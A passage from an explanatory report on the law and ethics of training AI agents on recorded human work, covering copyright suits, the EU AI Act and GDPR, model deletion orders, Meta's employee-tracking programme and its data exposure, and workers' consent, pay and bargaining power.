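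Neither ruling concerned video, and an agent trained on tutorials would raise the question of market harm in an unusual form. If people ask the agent to edit their spreadsheets, fewer of them will watch videos about spreadsheets. The videos' maker would lose viewers mainly because the agent does the job, not because it produces a competing video. A judge could see that as ordinary competition or as the kind of harm Chhabria described.

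YouTube's terms forbid automated downloading without permission, with narrow exceptions. In late 2024, YouTube added an opt-in setting that lets creators allow other companies to train on their videos. The setting only works if companies respect it, and it gives no say to other people recorded in a video, such as a colleague whose voice is in the background.

In January 2026, the makers of the YouTube channel h3h3 and two golf channels sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, after bringing similar cases against Nvidia, Meta and ByteDance. They allege that the companies bypassed YouTube's technical protections to collect videos for AI training. US law treats bypassing such protections as a separate wrong from infringing copyright, so a company could win on fair use and still lose because of how it obtained the files. That would matter a great deal to projects that depend on tens of thousands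 of downloaded tutorials.

### What the EU's AI Act does and doesn't ban

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV. Scraping is untargeted when it gathers as many faces as possible instead of looking for particular people. The rule does not ban training on surveillance footage in general.

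The ban applies to building tools that recognise individuals. It would cover a company that collected faces from millions of online videos so that its customers could identify strangers. It doesn't cover Behbahani and colleagues' simulated drivers, or a robot that learns to fold shirts from online video. According to the European Commission's guidelines, developers may collect faces for other purposes, such as training a model to generate pictures of imaginary people, without breaking this rule. This part of the Act therefore doesn't prohibit training an agent on footage of people, but the developer must still comply with the EU's general data protection law.

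### Legitimate interest under the GDPR

That law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Consent is one of six. Developers who train on large collections more often rely on another, legitimate interest, which has three tests. Their interest must be lawful and clearly stated, they must need the personal data to achieve it, and people's rights and interests must not outweigh it.

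In the Dutch roundabout example, the developers have a lawful interest in making simulations more realistic so that self-driving cars are safer. The second test is whether they need video of identifiable people, and they could keep only the tracks. The third test depends partly on what the people recorded would reasonably expect. Drivers may expect a city to monitor traffic, and the tracks reveal little about them, so the developers would have a reasonable case. Their case would be much weaker if they kept the faces and number plates, or sold the video on.

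In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied these tests to AI in its Opinion 28/2024. It accepted that legitimate interest can justify training a model, but only after a case-by-case assessment. People don't necessarily expect developers to train on information just because it is public. Developers can strengthen their case for legitimate interest by masking data, respecting websites' objections to scraping, or letting people opt out before training starts.

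Under the same opinion, a model isn't anonymous simply because it stores numbers instead of recordings. It counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from it, or get such data by asking it questions, using any means they are reasonably likely to have. The language model that reproduced patients' names from Yale's records would plainly fail this test, while a policy that outputs only steering angles might pass.

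The GDPR generally prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent or scientific research with safeguards. A legitimate interest is not enough by itself.

### When coded records stop being personal data

Developers often receive records in which codes replace names and someone else holds the key. The EU's highest court ruled on such data in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by the collapse of a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the agency could match the codes to names.

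The court held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people behind them. But the agency could still identify those people, and it had a duty to tell them who would receive their data. The court judged that duty from the agency's position when it collected the comments.

If a hospital sends coded records to an AI developer, the developer might therefore fall outside the GDPR, but the hospital would still have to tell patients about the transfer. Whether the developer is exempt depends largely on what counts as "reasonable means" of identifying patients. A developer that also holds location data or a large collection of named profiles could identify patients whom a small university team could not, so the same file might be personal data for the developer but not for the university team.

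In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would also state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, while giving people an unconditional right to object. Supporters say this would give developers certainty about what they may do. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities said the proposed definition of personal data went beyond the court's ruling and urged lawmakers not to adopt it. The changes need the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments, so developers cannot rely on them yet.

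### Deleting recordings, and deleting models

Under the GDPR, a person can ask a company to erase their data if they withdraw consent, if they object and the company has no overriding reason to continue, or if the company used the data unlawfully. Researchers can refuse if erasure would seriously damage their work. A company that has removed names to protect patients' privacy, and deleted the key linking names to recordings, may also be unable to comply because it can't tell which of 50,000 patients' recordings to erase.

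Deleting a recording is easier than removing its influence from a model trained on it. Developers can reduce the retraining required by dividing the training data among, say, 20 separate models and combining their predictions. Each recording then affects only one model, so developers need to retrain only a twentieth of the system to remove it. But each model learns from less data, so the combined system may perform worse, and developers can't apply the technique to a model already trained on all the data together. Blocking certain outputs is simpler, but it doesn't remove what the model memorised.

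According to the European Data Protection Board's opinion, national authorities may order a company to erase the unlawful data, the whole training dataset or the model itself if lesser measures would not be enough. Under the same opinion, if a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of using the model, although the authority can still punish the breach.

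In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models developed with its users' pictures, and the commission's 2023 order against Ring included a similar requirement. US copyright law also lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, but it is unclear when a trained model counts as one.

Such orders work best when one company holds the only copy. If a developer has published a model's weights, a regulator can make the developer take down the original file. But other people may have already downloaded the model and built new ones from it, much as researchers did with the video of Duke's students.

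## Can workers refuse to have their work recorded for training?

In the United States, one employee acting alone usually has no legal right to refuse to have their work recorded for training. Employees in much of Europe have stronger protection. An employee who objects may have to take it up with the company that pays their wages and owns the computer, whereas a patient who opts out of an AI project can still see a doctor. Workers in either place have more influence when they object together, as Meta's staff did in 2026.

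### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026, Meta told its US staff that it was installing software to log their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the company wanted the data to train agents that do office work. It called the programme the Model Capability Initiative, or MCI. Meta's models had trouble with basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and a memo told employees they could help "simply by doing their daily work".

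Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents do most of the work while people direct and review them. He also wanted agents to notice when an employee had to step in, so the agents could do better next time. Staff who work alongside an agent every day could supply the kind of corrections used in DAgger, which are missing from old logs.

Meta also had a reason to prefer its own employees to hired demonstrators. In leaked audio of a staff meeting, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that Meta's employees were more intelligent on average than the people a company could hire for such tasks.

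Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes many of the questions staff asked and how Bosworth answered them. Their main concerns and Meta's response to each are below.

| Concern | Meta's position in April |
|---|---|
| The software could record health details, financial details or users' personal information | It had safeguards for "sensitive content", which it did not describe. Staff with concerns should perhaps avoid personal email on work computers |
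| Had anyone reviewed the privacy risks? | Yes, in "the usual kind" of privacy review |
| Managers could use the data to judge people | Meta would use it only to train models, not in performance reviews |
| Could employees opt out? | Not on a work laptop |
| Agents might replace them | People would direct the agents, review their work and help them improve |

MCI collected more than many employees had expected. In May, Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters that it drew on more than 200 apps and websites. Ticong (2026) notes in *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* that it could also capture emails and direct messages that colleagues outside the United States sent to American staff. According to Engadget's *Meta's employee mouse tracking program could reportedly violate EU privacy laws*, Meta said it had told those colleagues about the tool, but it had not asked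 for their agreement.

Employees handed out flyers for a petition against the programme. The petition had about 1,500 signatures by early June and later passed 1,800, a little over 2% of a global workforce of around 80,000. The share must have been higher among the US staff the programme affected. When the flyers were handed out, staff in the UK, whose computers MCI did not cover, had already begun recruiting for a union, United Tech and Allied Workers, according to The Next Web (2026).

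Meta made some concessions on 2 June. Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026) reports that employees could now pause the software for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for an exemption. According to DIGIT, those who could apply included people working from home with limited bandwidth, since staff had complained that the software drained their batteries and used a lot of data. An employee would have had to pause the software at least 16 times to keep an eight-hour day out of the logs. The petitioners still wanted Meta to scrap the programme.

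### How the data got out

Sixteen days later, Meta discovered that unauthorised staff could access data from MCI. Stephane Kasriel, the vice president who had announced the pause button, said engineers applied a fix within four hours. The fix failed, and on 22 June an engineer warned colleagues that anyone in the company could still read the databases. Meta suspended the programme that day.

The exposed records included private conversations, transcripts, full prompts and information about employees' performance. *Meta Pauses Internal AI-Training Program After Internal Data Exposure*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, gives the number of database tables as roughly 45,000. Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 0 is the most serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta pauses mandatory AI training program that tracked employee keystrokes*. The company said it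 had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

In an interview covered by The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, Bosworth said that only a handful of people could reach the original data, but a researcher had put a processed version of it somewhere less secure. Other workplace recordings carry the same risk. Training a model usually involves cutting, converting and labelling the data, and each step can create another copy that the restrictions on the original may not protect.

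In the same interview, Bosworth said Meta had widened the opt-outs because it was collecting too much similar data and needed variety more than volume. That may be true, but it is incomplete, because Meta had firmly refused any opt-out in April and changed its policy after weeks of protest. Bosworth also described an "infinite pause", which is more generous than the 30-minute pause in the June memo.

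The protest probably helped to bring about the pause button and the exemptions, though its full effect is unclear. Meta suspended MCI because of the exposed data, and might have kept it running otherwise.

By mid-September, the programme was suspended but not cancelled. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta indicated MCI would be optional if it returned. The company had not explained how it used the data it already had, or whether it had trained any models on it. Kasriel said in June that Meta had gathered enough data to assess the tool's long-term value, so at least some of it may have served as a trial. Opting out of a future version would not by itself remove the keystrokes Meta had already recorded.

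### Work from past jobs

Other developers pay outsiders for recordings or examples of work. In January 2026, OpenAI was reportedly using the training-data company Handshake AI to ask contractors to upload real presentations, spreadsheets and other work from previous jobs. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, adds that the contractors were told to remove confidential material first.

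Unlike Meta's staff, these contractors could turn the task down, but their former employers had no such choice. US copyright law normally gives an employer ownership of what its employees create as part of their jobs, and a confidentiality agreement can continue after someone leaves. A clerk who uploads an old spreadsheet of invoices may therefore be giving away a former employer's property.

Removing the confidential parts is also difficult. The clerk could delete the suppliers' names but leave their prices, which a competitor might recognise. If the clerk misses something, the former employer could hold both the clerk and the developer responsible.

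### Cameras on the factory floor

Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* reports that factory workers in India often wear head-mounted cameras or smart glasses while they do routine tasks such as folding and packing. Their position is in some ways weaker than that of Meta's staff, who knew what the recordings were for and had the time and expertise to argue about them. Nobody had explained the cameras to Shoba Kirubakaran, the textile worker in Karur, and wearing a camera without an explanation is not informed consent.

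A factory owner can let a robotics company onto the premises, but that permission doesn't settle whether workers can be recorded, because their movements, voices and conversations are also personal information. An employee who regrets appearing in a public collection such as RoboCap-10k can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

People who film their own chores have more control because they choose when to switch on the camera. Some robotics companies offer them between $10 and $150 an hour, but this is usually a single payment for video the company can use for years. They may also film relatives or flatmates who haven't agreed to it. Ownership of the video depends on the contract, and if the contract transfers all rights, the person who filmed the chores has no claim on a robot trained on the video.

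In October 2026, Outlier, Scale AI's platform for people who train AI models, faced complaints about a different kind of monitoring, that of the trainers themselves. The company denied the complaints. AI trainers have already agreed to produce training data, so the dispute is about how closely a company may watch them while they do so. It is not evidence that Outlier turned other people's ordinary jobs into training data.

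### Why an employee's agreement counts for less

Consent normally requires a real chance to say no. An employee who refuses may worry about the next promotion or round of layoffs, even if the employer makes no threats. That worry was understandable at Meta. In the week that news of MCI broke, the company confirmed that it would cut about 8,000 jobs. Carolan (2026), in *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*, doubts that staff in that position could truly consent.

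Making participation voluntary would remove some of this pressure, but one person's agreement can still harm their colleagues. Suppose ten clerks do the same job, and their employer offers each $500 to record it. Recordings from any three would be enough to train an agent, which would then cost all ten clerks $20,000 each in lost earnings.

A clerk who expects at least three colleagues to accept has no financial reason to refuse, because the employer would build the agent anyway and the clerk would miss out on the $500. If all ten clerks reason this way, they all accept without being forced to, and each ends up $19,500 worse off.

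The example assumes that the agent harms everyone and that the clerks can't coordinate, and neither is always true. But it is realistic that a few recordings can stand in for many. In the Minecraft experiments, labelled play beyond about 100 hours brought little or no improvement, and Bosworth said that repeated examples of the same thing collapse into one. One employee's refusal therefore protects their privacy much more than their job.

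### American law

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law sets no limit on monitoring workers. She said state laws require at most that employers inform workers in broad terms. New York, for example, requires employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. An employee who objects can complain or leave, but the notice doesn't give them a right to refuse monitoring and keep their job.

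California, where Meta has its headquarters, goes somewhat further. Since 2023, the state's privacy law has let employees of larger companies see the personal data their employer holds about them and ask the employer to delete it, although there are many exceptions. The law also lets people opt out of the sale or sharing of their data, but that wouldn't normally stop an employer from training its own models.

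Workers have better protection when they act as a group. Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees who join together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer therefore generally can't punish them for signing a petition like the one at Meta. Managers don't have this protection. An employer may also have to negotiate with a union over recording. The National Labor Relations Board ruled in 1997 that a company had to bargain with its union over hidden cameras in the workplace, and a union could argue that recording every keystroke is at least as intrusive.

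### European law

Meta did not introduce MCI in Europe, and Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, told Reuters that European law would probably prohibit it. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given. European regulators advise that employees usually can't consent freely to an employer's request, because they depend on the employer and may fear the consequences of refusing.

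An employer would therefore need another legal basis, most likely legitimate interest, and would have to show that it needed the data. Meta would have found this difficult, because it could have paid volunteers to record similar tasks, and its chief technology officer said that collecting more of the same kind of data was of little use. Recording almost everyone is hard to justify as necessary if a smaller and more varied group would be enough.

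National employment law also limits monitoring. Italy explicitly bans employers from electronically monitoring employees' productivity. German courts have allowed employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional circumstances, such as when they suspect a serious crime.

Germany also gives employees a say before monitoring starts. Staff in most workplaces can elect a works council to represent them in dealings with management. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor how employees behave or perform, even if it promises not to use the technology that way. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Under these rules, Meta's assurance that it would keep MCI out of performance reviews would not have exempted it from negotiating. However, a works council could agree to the recording, which might make it harder for an individual employee to object.

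These protections may still apply to Meta's programme, MCI, even though it was supposed to exclude Europe. MCI could record European employees' messages on American colleagues' screens, and a legal expert told Reuters that capturing even a limited amount of European employees' data could break the GDPR. No regulator appears to have ruled on this.

European law also mainly protects workers as individuals. The AI Act bans most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, and it requires employers to tell staff about certain uses of AI in personnel decisions. Li Andersson, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, told Carolan that privacy is the wrong starting point for a programme like MCI, because Meta wants the pooled labour of its workers and has little interest in how any one of them behaves. Even perfect anonymisation would not meet this objection, because an agent can learn to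 correct invoices from recordings of a thousand clerks without their names.

### Are workers training their replacements?

Platformer compares MCI to Taylorism, the practice of timing factory workers with a stopwatch so that managers could break skilled jobs into simple steps and give them to lower-paid workers. Once the skill is written down, the employer depends less on the person who had it. Ajunwa uses the term "captured capital" for data that firms take from workers who have no real choice and use to automate their workplaces. On this view, employees who are recorded produce a dataset as well as their usual work, but their wages cover only the usual work.

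The data could also affect people outside Meta. Carolan points out that the company hopes to sell its agents to other employers. A clerk at a firm that has never recorded anyone might therefore compete with an agent trained on somebody else's keystrokes.

Employers can reasonably reply that people have always passed on their skills, to apprentices and to colleagues who later took over their jobs, and nobody expects a royalty for it. An agent that handles dropdown menus could also leave employees with the more interesting parts of their work. But the comparison with apprentices is weaker than it looks, because an apprentice takes years to train and can fill only one job at a time, whereas a company can run as many copies of an agent as it can afford.

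There is little evidence so far that people have lost their jobs because of recordings of their work. The layoffs at Meta were due to begin on 20 May, about a month after staff learned of MCI, which left very little time to collect the data, train an agent and put it to work. Meta described the cuts as a push for efficiency while it spent up to $135 billion that year, largely on AI. It has never said that MCI produced a working agent. Reuters also mentions 30,000 job cuts at Amazon and the loss of nearly half the workforce at the financial technology firm Block, but these cuts don't show whether recordings contributed.

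The fear could be right even without visible layoffs, because a company can also reduce its workforce by not hiring. Meta, for example, decided to leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. If an agent made such jobs unnecessary, no particular person would lose one, and the loss would be very hard to trace to the data.

Workers who refuse to be recorded may still lose their jobs to AI agents, which can learn general computer skills from online tutorials or by practising on virtual machines. The best agents already outscore people on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Recordings matter more for knowledge that exists only inside a firm, such as which suppliers' invoices usually contain mistakes and when a manager will want to see a correction. Employees with this knowledge have the most to lose by sharing it, but they also have the most bargaining power.

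### Pay and ownership

The simplest proposal is to pay people for recordings. Developers could probably afford to pay more than they do, because preparing the video often costs more than recording it. Based on an estimate quoted by EconoTimes, doubling the entire cost of recording would raise the total cost by only 13–17%.

But an hourly rate pays employees for the time they spend recording, which may have little to do with what they stand to lose. Baker and colleagues estimated that about $2,000 of labelled play would have been enough for most of their Minecraft results. To the ten clerks in the example, $500 each looks like a bonus for no extra work until the agent is introduced and puts their jobs at risk.

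The price could also be set as it is for digital replicas of Hollywood actors. Under the contract that ended the 2023 actors' strike, a studio needs an actor's consent to make a digital replica of them for a film, and if it uses the replica in their place, it must pay for the days they would otherwise have worked. An equivalent rule for clerks would link their pay to the work the agent takes over. It would be harder to apply, because an agent trained on a thousand clerks does not represent any particular clerk in the way that a replica represents one recognisable actor.

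Ownership raises the same difficulty. Employees have little claim to the recordings under current US law, because the employer owns the work, the equipment and usually the logs. European data protection law gives people rights over their personal data, such as access and sometimes erasure, but not ownership or a share of the profits. New legislation could give employees property rights in their recordings, but if each employee could sell those rights separately, the ten clerks would be in the same position as before, because the employer would need only three of them to sell.

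### Bargaining and bans

Collective bargaining addresses that problem. If the ten clerks negotiate together, they can turn down any offer below $20,000 each, or $200,000 in total. An employer that expects to gain more than this from the agent can pay them and still profit. The clerks have less bargaining power if the employer can record another office or buy an agent trained by another company. An agreement covering the whole industry would therefore protect them better than one covering a single firm.

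Screenwriters' 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios preserved their union's right to argue that training AI on writers' scripts is prohibited, but did not settle whether it is. Writers and actors have strong unions and produce work that audiences can recognise. Most office workers have neither advantage. The union drive at Meta began in the UK, where employees were not covered by the software that prompted the petition.

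Lawmakers have focused on how employers use AI to manage people. In December 2025, the European Parliament voted by 451 to 45 for proposals that would restrict automated decisions on hiring and firing and give workers more say in how employers use these systems. The European Commission told Carolan in May 2026 that it was looking at a Quality Jobs Act for the end of the year, which might cover algorithmic management. A law limited to algorithmic management could have little effect on programmes like MCI, because collecting data to train a model is different from using a model to decide whom to dismiss.

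A ban on using ordinary work as training data would go further, and Meta's petitioners demanded one for their own company. It would protect employees who can't safely refuse, whether or not they have a union. Developers would probably then buy more recordings from contractors, possibly in countries with weaker protection, so a ban in one place could shift the recording to people like the textile workers in Karur. A narrower rule could allow recording only when employees volunteer, their representatives have agreed the terms, and the employer can't penalise anyone who declines. Employers would get less data, though the loss might be small if Bosworth is right about what models need.
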